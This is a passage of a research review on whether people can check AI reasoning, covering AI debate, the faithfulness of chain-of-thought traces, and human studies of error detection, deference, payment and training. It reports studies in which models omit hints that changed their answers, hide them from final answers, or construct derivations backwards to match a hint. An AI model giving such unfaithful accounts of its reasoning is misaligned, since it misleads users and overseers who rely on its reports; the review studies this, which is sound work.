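*Debate* gives the job of finding the weak step to an opponent. One AI system defends an answer while another attacks it, and a human judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the two systems narrow their disagreement until it rests on something small enough to check. Suppose the defender says that the heat pump will save the household money:

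1. The critic accepts the running costs but points out that the pump costs £3,000 more than a boiler.
2. The defender replies that a government grant covers the difference.
3. The critic says that the grant closed to new applicants last year.
4. The judge looks up the grant's closing date.

The judge has settled the dispute without checking the efficiency, the prices or the arithmetic. Narrowing the dispute can be quick even when the argument is long. If the critic has to say which half of a 64-step calculation contains the first mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, six rounds reduce the dispute to one step.

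Each system has to answer the other's points, so readers see more than arguments on both sides. The setup also partly answers the objection about omitted steps, because a critic that wins by overturning the answer has a strong incentive, which a summariser lacks, to look for a missing premise.

The method works only if the critic can find the flaw, though, and it may not if both systems learned the same false fact. The disputed step also has to affect the answer. Otherwise a critic could win easily by attacking an irrelevant claim, such as that heat pumps first went on sale in 2010, so the rules should require it to show how the conclusion would change. A debate about any single step would miss small errors that matter only in combination, such as slightly wrong efficiencies for both the pump and the boiler.

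Finally, the judge has to be able to check the step that remains. A closing date on a government website is easy to check. If the dispute comes down to how much a pump's efficiency falls in freezing weather, the judge may have nothing to go on except which system argues better. A fair test of debate would therefore use questions that the judges can't already answer, and would count how often the critic leads them to abandon a right answer as well as a wrong one.

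## The case against reading AI reasoning as an explanation

Tools such as RETRACE and ReasonDiag make reasoning traces easier to read. Kambhampati, who also worked on the study of false trust in explanations, worries that people who read traces closely will mistake them for a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Goldberg and a group led by Fazl Barez at Oxford share this worry. All of them accept that writing a trace helps models get answers right and that a trace sometimes contains a good argument, but they deny that it reliably shows why the model gave its answer.

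### What a faithful explanation would be

An explanation of a model's answer is *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the model to give that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. In one of its examples, a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

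1. *Causal relevance*: each step has to affect the answer. A trace fails this test if it gives the third side as 16 cm and then uses 13 cm in the sum without comment.
2. *Causal dependence*: the answer has to come from the reasoning. Suppose the question includes a false line saying that the three sides add up to 32 cm, and the model copies that total without mentioning where it came from. The steps about triangles are then not the reason it answered 32.
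3. *Completeness*: the explanation has to include every important cause.
4. *Soundness*: the reasoning has to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three requirements, because an account of a model's reasoning can be accurate even when the reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness isn't strictly required, but then describe all four requirements as necessary.

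An explanation can be incomplete even when its arithmetic and the answer are both correct. Barez and colleagues cite researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its output gave the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method gives 95, but the explanation left out the table.

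Other researchers often assume that written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning. It classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as making central claims that depend on the written steps reflecting a model's real computation.

### How text can help a model without explaining it

Text could help a model find an answer without showing how the model found it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an analogy. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, do several calculations in their head for each word they wrote, and use private abbreviations. The board would hold what they needed to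 continue, but an onlooker could easily misread it.

A language model also writes one token at a time, and only the text carries information from one token to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a program that produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by calculating each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers, but they don't show its formula. Another program could add 10 to each number when writing its working and subtract 10 when reading the number back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 as its working and still give 42 as its answer.

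These examples show that a trace could mislead readers, but not how often real traces do. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know one cause of the answer.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers usually test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one option. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen (not the Chen behind ReasonDiag) and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more complete.

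Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and a leaked answer key. The models acknowledged the hints far more often than in the 2025 results, at rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

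Most people never see the trace, so it matters whether the answer itself mentions the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested, and searched the traces and answers separately for words such as "professor" and "leaked".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
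| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In these cases, about 88% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 33% of the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer in 92.5% of its cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

A word search can't distinguish a trace that acknowledges the hint mattered from one that uses a word such as "source" or "pattern" in passing, and longer traces are more likely to contain such words by chance. The 88% is therefore probably too high, but the gap between traces and answers is very large.

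Training can make omissions more common. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment on arithmetic problems that came with hints, 75% of which were correct. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more often as training went on, but its traces seldom mentioned them. Modified training methods made the traces more faithful, so better training may reduce the problem.

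Critics of these tests argue that an account can leave something out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words has to compress the reasoning and can't include every influence. A trace might omit a hint and still contain enough detail for an observer to predict the model's answer. This is a fair defence of leaving out minor influences, but it is less convincing for a hint that changed the answer, and Barez and colleagues only require a trace to include the important causes.

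### Whether readers can tell which sentences mattered

Even if a trace mentions everything important, readers may be wrong about which sentences influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg studied traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school mathematics problems. They found causal links between sentences by deleting some and having the model rewrite later ones, then tested 80 people on those links.

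Each participant answered 50 questions. Each question highlighted a target sentence and listed four earlier sentences, only one of which would have changed the target if it had been missing. As a clue, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

Nobody scored above 48%. The overall average of 29% hides a difference between the models, because readers averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than others, and people did no better on questions they spent longer on. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers agreed on an answer, but the favourite was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract says 42%, which isn't a whole number of questions out of 25.)

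Readers scored below the 25% guessing rate on Qwen's traces, which suggests that particular wrong options attracted them. In one problem, a computer restarts when a download is 40% complete, and the download has to begin again. The target sentence was a question about whether this means losing all the progress. Readers most often chose the earlier sentence saying that the download has to start again, but the correct choice was "First, let me break down the problem into parts."

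But the sentence that readers preferred matters to someone checking the answer, because the whole process takes 160 minutes if the download starts again and would take 120 if it could continue from where it stopped. As with the remark about breaking down the sprint problem, readers score well on the test by finding a causal link, even where a different sentence matters more to the logic. Low scores therefore show that people can't safely infer from a sentence's importance to the argument that it influenced what the model wrote next, not that people are bad at finding the steps on which an answer depends.

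The test can also misjudge how much a sentence matters. The model wrote each replacement only once, on a setting that always picks the most likely next token. If two continuations were almost equally likely, a trivial deletion could switch the model from one to the other and make the deleted sentence look crucial. A deletion can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often bring a deleted idea back later in the trace, so removing a sentence once doesn't show what would happen if the idea never appeared.

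### Measuring a sentence's influence by resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reduce the first of these problems by running the model many times:

1. They cut the trace just before a sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. They put the sentence back and let the model finish another 100 times.
3. From the first set, they keep only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different.
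4. They compare the final answers in the two sets.

If *p(a)* is the share of runs without the sentence that end in answer *a*, and *q(a)* is the share of runs with it, then:

importance = sum over all answers *a* of *p(a)* × log(*p(a)* / *q(a)*)

The sentence's importance is zero if it doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers 19 in 40% of runs without the sentence and 90% of runs with it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms.

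Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from one model, half of which ended in a wrong answer. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the final answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. The researchers call the work preliminary, and 20 traces are too few to establish a general rule.

One of the problems shows that a sentence can influence a model's answer without being needed to justify it. The model had to say how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of finishing with the right answer, 19, rose sharply. But someone checking the answer doesn't need the conversion. The digit 6 is 110 in binary, so the first 6 takes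 three digits and the other four take four each, for a total of 19. The model didn't explain why the answer is 19 rather than 20 until sentence 66, long after it had reached 19.

Influential sentences can also look just like sentences with no influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a step changes the chance that the model will finish with the answer it originally gave. In one geometry trace, the model suggested that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again, which had no effect on that chance. A later sentence, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A," raised it from about 52% to 94%.

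Du and colleagues tested whether AI systems could identify the influential steps from the text. The best system they tried without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Systems trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces with right answers. The study didn't test people, who might do better, but the results from readers in the deletion study give little reason to expect that. A course in close reading seems unlikely to teach this skill, because the skill depends on information largely missing from the text.

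Du and colleagues also point out that a logically necessary step can have no influence by their measure. A strong model working on an easy logic problem might reach the right answer from any point in the trace. A step that evaluates part of the problem then doesn't raise the chance of success, even though the answer would be wrong if that step were false.

On easy questions, a model may settle on its answer long before the trace shows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could predict the final answer from the internal activity of two large models well before a system reading the text could, especially when the question only required recall. They found more genuine reasoning on hard science questions. Steps that showed backtracking or a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal estimate of the answer shifted greatly. Readers therefore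 have some reason to look harder at such steps, even though the rest of the trace may be a poor guide to what happened.

### Whether a readable explanation is a faithful one

Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people questions and answers with one of four kinds of text. (The paper's introduction says 125 people, but the study had four groups of 25.) One group saw traces from DeepSeek-R1. A second saw summaries of those traces, and a third saw after-the-fact explanations, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw verified traces, which a program had assembled from the relevant facts in the source passage.

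| Text shown | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Verified trace | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People also rated raw traces lowest for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although the raw trace was the only one of the four texts that DeepSeek-R1 had written while working out its answer. The verified traces, which they rated highest, were unrelated to how the model had reasoned. People evidently felt they understood the model when they read a clear argument for its answer.

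This supports the sceptics' worry, although Bhambri and colleagues collected ratings and did not test people's understanding. It also creates a problem for designers, because summaries are easier to read than traces but can leave out statements of uncertainty and backtracking, which are among the few parts of the trace that seem to reflect what the model was doing.

### Judging an argument and explaining a model

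Defenders of close reading can reply that an argument's validity doesn't depend on what caused someone to write it. The triangle's perimeter is 30 cm whether the model used Pythagoras' theorem, remembered the answer or copied it from a hint. Anyone can check that 25 and 144 make 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30. *State over Tokens* accepts that a trace can be a valid proof of an answer without being the computation that produced it.

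We think this reply is right about every step that the reader can check independently. A homeowner who works out the break-even efficiency of a heat pump doesn't need to know whether the AI system did the same calculation. The sceptics' objection therefore doesn't apply to most of argument mapping, in which readers work out what the conclusion needs without claiming anything about what went on inside the model.

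The reply fails when the reader has to trust the model for a step. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, giving an answer of 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8. A reader could check the cosine with a calculator without knowing about the hint, but one who trusted the model to have calculated it would be relying on a number produced to match the hint.

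The same thing could happen with a fact. Suppose the homeowner mentions that the installer promises an efficiency of 4.0, and the AI system replies that pumps of this type usually achieve 4.0 in similar houses. The homeowner now seems to have two sources for the figure. But if the AI system just repeated the installer's claim, the only source is someone who wants to sell the pump. The homeowner needs to know where the figure came from, and the answers in Young's study usually left out that kind of information. The study used exam questions with planted hints, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

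Judgements are even harder to check. An AI system might say that a treatment works because the trials that found a benefit were better designed than those that didn't. Someone who has read the trials can assess that claim, however the model arrived at it. Other readers are relying on the model to have compared the trials fairly. However carefully they read the explanation, they can't tell whether it did so or settled on the conclusion first and then found fault with the trials that disagreed. To check the claim, they have to look at the trials or find someone who has.

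## Do readers miss errors because they cannot find them or because they do not look?

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have read it carefully and missed the mistake, or may never have checked it. Readers who lack the skill to find mistakes need instruction, such as a term of argument mapping, but that would do little for someone who never reads past the answer. Readers who have the skill but don't use it need a reason to check, such as payment or a prompt, or a display that makes checking easier. Payment would do little for someone who can't tell that a premise is missing.

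### Planted errors in moral arguments

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online crowd workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Each worker judged one case and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

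The researchers began with AI-written reasoning that they had checked for mistakes. An AI judge scored how much the verdict depended on each sentence. The researchers then planted an error in some of the reasoning and left the rest clean. They created omissions by deleting an important sentence and smoothing over the gap, contradictions by reversing an important sentence's claim, and inventions by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

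They also gave each situation two verdicts, one that matched its label in a published set of moral scenarios and one that didn't. The table shows the share of readers who said the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | All readers | Verdict matched the label | Verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
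| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

With 15.5% as the false alarm rate, d′ is about 0.75 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions. Boredom can't explain the misses, because each person read only one piece of reasoning, and the first question was directly about errors. The rates stayed stable when the researchers excluded people who answered quickly. This suggests that readers lacked skill, but nobody earned more for a right answer, so some may still have been careless.

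### Why omissions are the hard case

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture, but they have no such clue when the AI leaves out a step the conclusion depends on. Suppose an AI argues that a man was wrong to ride off on a bicycle because it belonged to a neighbour who hadn't lent it to him. If the part about the neighbour is left out, many readers will assume that the man stole the bicycle and won't notice that the step is missing. Twardy's students filled gaps in their own maps in the same way.

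Park and colleagues suggest that some readers thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Passing over a gap is often reasonable, since every ordinary argument leaves things out and a reader who objected to every gap would accept almost nothing. The deleted sentences also came from reasoning the researchers had already checked, so readers who filled the gaps were probably adding something true. The gap in the heat-pump reply is more dangerous because the missing premise, that the pump doesn't cost too much to buy, may be false. The 39.4% therefore measures how often people notice a gap, but not how often they accept a conclusion that depends on a false unstated premise.

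AI models found omissions hard too. The six that Park and colleagues tested caught 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference:

| What the researchers asked an AI judge to do | Omissions caught | Clean reasoning wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there was an error | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Look for any of three defined types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
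| Look especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Definitions of the error types more than doubled the share of omissions caught, without adding false alarms. A short explanation of what an omission is could help people a great deal if they respond the same way, but Park and colleagues did not test this. Such a lesson could also lead people to see missing premises where there are none, as happened with the judge that concentrated on them (last row).

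Park and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common error in real AI reasoning, though the evidence for this is weaker. In one check, their judge flagged errors in 23% of one model's explanations, but it had also flagged 20% of the reasoning they knew to be free of errors.

### Agreement and tone

Readers who flagged a planted error gave the verdict an average agreement score of 3.30. Readers who missed one gave it 4.08, close to the 4.21 average when the reasoning had no planted error. Finding an error is itself a reason to agree less, so, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, these scores don't show that agreement makes people careless.

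The comparison between verdicts is more informative, because the researchers chose which verdict each reader saw. Readers flagged every kind of reasoning more often when the verdict didn't match the label, including clean reasoning. For omissions, d′ was about 1.3 when the verdict matched and 0.6 when it didn't. An unwelcome verdict therefore seems to have made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. (The estimate for matching verdicts is rough, because a false alarm rate of 4% represents only about four people.)

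Some of those extra false alarms may have been justified. If an argument's conclusion is false, at least one of its steps must be wrong, so it makes sense to search harder when the conclusion looks wrong. But readers may not search at all when a false conclusion seems plausible.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include reasoning without errors, since readers flagged about 58% of the flawed reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, so we can't tell from these rates whether it made readers worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning or only less willing to report errors.

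Moral scenarios are an unusual test of error detection. The labels record what annotators agreed on, and readers can't settle a moral disagreement by measuring something or looking it up. Readers also didn't have to name the error, so some may have flagged flawed reasoning because of something other than its actual error. The rates could be very different for doctors checking a dosage or homeowners checking a gas bill.

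### Errors in plain sight

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the error easy to find. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw one, which deserved 2. They told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what score the work should get.

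A teacher who left the score at 5 would have been off by three points. When the score was too low, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger for those who thought the score came from an AI. When the score was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

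Lack of skill can't easily explain the effect of the label, because both groups had the same list. Lack of effort may not explain it either. A teacher could count four correct answers, see that 8 would be fair and still stay close to 5, thinking the AI might be right. That teacher would have found the error and deferred anyway, so a lesson in finding errors or a prompt to look again might not help. Goulas and colleagues describe the effect as deference, but they did not ask teachers whether they had noticed that the score was wrong.

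The researchers suggest that teachers deferred to harsh AI scores because they saw the system as competent. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers gave those ratings after choosing a score, and they rated human graders as more able than the AI even when the scores were harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The effect was clear only among teachers who were confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about such comparisons, but familiarity with technology doesn't seem to have protected these teachers.

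### Whether doubt leads to checking

Readers can also suspect an error and do nothing about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to systems such as airline chatbots and medical assistants. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A passenger might doubt what a chatbot says about refunds and book the flight anyway. Another might check the wrong page of the airline's website and be reassured.

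Their table covers 18 studies. All examine reliance, but only two examine scepticism and six examine verification. None examines both scepticism and verification, so they can't show how often doubtful users go on to check. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which 77 people worked with an AI model whose answers contained planted misinformation. One habit of the people who relied on it too much was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it.

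General warnings help little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warnings about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, perhaps because people then knew what to check. Source citations also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which fits the view that people check more when checking is easy.

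### Whether payment helps

If people miss errors because they aren't trying, paying them for accuracy should help. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy.

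The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count, and only 21% of people accepted one correct figure that required similar knowledge. These results suggest that people lacked knowledge, since the same people did well on errors they could see by comparing numbers. But the bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a better one might have worked.

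Effort also had some influence. When people had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. A form that asks readers to correct each error they report may therefore discourage reporting.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a much larger effect with a different task. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). That raises d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2, so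 they were better at telling right advice from wrong as well as more suspicious.

The paid group also solved more puzzles without the chatbot (64.2% compared with 42.4%), which suggests that many people in the other group could have done better by trying harder. But Shaw and Nave did not test payment separately from feedback, and feedback teaches people that the chatbot is sometimes wrong. Even with both payment and feedback, people accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong advice.

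The two studies are compatible if payment helps only when the reader already has the necessary skill. Many people can solve a short puzzle if they think longer, but thinking longer won't help them apply an accounting rule they have never learned.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear at most 10% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security staff also tend to miss targets more often when they are rare.

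People can miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly, or because they aren't paying attention. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets on 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

An attentive reader may also miss rare errors by following a sensible rule. In the model behind d′, an answer that arouses suspicion *x* is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to arouse that much suspicion if it is flawed as if it is sound. If a share *p* of answers are flawed, multiplying that ratio by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the odds that this answer is flawed. A reader who minds misses and false alarms equally should flag it when the odds are better than even, which puts the threshold at:

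c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

For a reader with a d′ of 1.56, the best threshold for rejecting an answer is 0.78 when half the answers are flawed, and the reader catches about 78% of the errors. When only 2% are flawed, the threshold rises to about 3.3 and the reader catches about 4%. With the same skill and attention, the reader now needs far stronger evidence to reject an answer. If missing an error is 49 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 0.78. Incentives can therefore change how many errors people catch without changing their skill or attention.

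Suppose instead that the reader keeps flagging 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, which also gives a d′ of 1.56. If two of 100 answers are wrong, the reader will on average flag 1.4 wrong answers and 14.7 right ones. Only about 9% of the flags will be correct, so the reader shouldn't reject every answer they flag.

The flags are still useful for deciding what to check. A flagged answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as an average one, while an unflagged answer has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a five-minute check always shows whether an answer is wrong, checking the flagged answers takes about 80 minutes, or just under an hour per error caught. Checking all 100 answers would catch both errors but take more than four hours per error.

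Making people better at finding rare targets is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers led by Jeremy Wolfe tried seven methods and only one increased detection. That method, which inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, though target frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

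All of this research concerns images, so its figures may not apply to arguments. But it gives reason to doubt that people will catch errors as well in daily use as they do in experiments where errors are common. Beck and colleagues, for instance, planted errors in four of the seven tables they scored, a far higher rate than a user of a reliable AI system would see.

### A trial that could settle the question

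*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) says that the effect of incentives on people who decide with AI advice remains largely unexplored. To separate skill from effort, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. One would receive instruction in finding load-bearing steps, another payment for correct verdicts, a third both, and the last neither. The main explanations predict different results:

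| What readers lack | Instruction alone | Payment alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Higher d′ | Little change | About the same as instruction alone |
| Effort | Little change | Higher d′ | About the same as payment alone |
| Skill and effort | Little change | Little change | Higher d′ |

The payment should reward people for accepting sound answers as well as rejecting flawed ones, since otherwise it would encourage suspicion. Researchers should give feedback only at the end, so that it doesn't become a second form of instruction. If they used a prompt instead of payment, they should ask people only to check the answer carefully, because a prompt to look for missing premises would teach part of the skill.

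Before giving a verdict, readers should also say how doubtful they are and which step worries them. The researchers should record whether readers open any sources. That would show whether doubtful readers check, and whether some find the error and accept the answer anyway. Some of the omissions should hide a false premise, like the purchase price of the heat pump, so that missing one leads to a wrong verdict. The researchers should run the whole trial once with errors in half the answers and once with errors in only a few.

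An experiment testing both instruction and payment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations from either one. It would need about 1,400 to detect whether payment helps people with instruction by 0.3 standard deviations more than it helps people without instruction, because that requires estimating the difference between two differences.

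## Does training change how people handle AI answers?

Argument mapping and practice on flawed reasoning have raised scores on tests built from human writing, but higher scores may not mean that people handle AI answers any better. Other researchers have tested lessons about AI itself, from a short warning to a semester of coursework. Some lessons taught people that AI systems make mistakes, others how the systems work, and others which questions a particular model gets wrong. In one study, people had a logic lesson just before they judged an AI's text.

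Several of these studies had people rate their own understanding of AI, which shows whether a lesson made them feel more capable. Fewer measured whether people rejected more wrong answers, and even fewer measured whether they still accepted right ones.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people looked at tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a made-up disease. The rule was simple: in one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had one particular mix of cells. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

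The table shows how often people misclassified samples with that mix. For the second experiment, we have averaged two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people heard about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
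| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings work. In the first, though, the group told of the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the group told the error rate did not differ significantly from the group told the accuracy.

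The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI's advice, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

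Most people seem to have known without a warning that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 82% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors. In the first, people who had heard nothing about accuracy put the error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. They also had the skill to do better, since people working alone got only 4% of the samples wrong. A warning in this task could therefore only encourage people to use an ability they already had. It did not noticeably make them reject correct labels, but anyone could see that those labels were correct by looking at the cells, whereas a correct drug dosage is harder for a reader to recognise.

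The medical students whom a standard warning failed to influence took part in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. They may have had little trust left to lose. Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far someone moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who starts at 40%, is advised 80% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, students in the trial gave feedback attributed to ChatGPT significantly less weight than people give advice on average. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that below some level of credibility, further warnings have little effect. If so, their result doesn't show that a warning would fail with people who trust the system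 completely.

A trial by Bo and colleagues comes closer to the problem of judging AI reasoning. As Blanchard and colleagues describe it, 400 people used AI advice to solve LSAT logic problems and estimate quantities from images. A permanent disclaimer and two changes to how the advice appeared each reduced acceptance of wrong advice in at least some conditions. But none of the three generally made people better at relying on the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Some people became more confident after making a poor choice.

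### Teaching how AI works

A longer lesson could explain why AI systems make mistakes. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose between pairs of responses to earn a reward. The tutorial also covers persuasion, with examples of manipulative messages and emotional appeals. Of the 274 people in the analysis, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI.

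People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.22 out of 70, compared with 51.44 in the video group, an effect size of about 0.58 by our calculation. These ratings don't show whether their understanding was correct, but Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour. Each person talked to an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

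The odds that the agent would succeed were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). If an agent persuaded half of the untrained people, it would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

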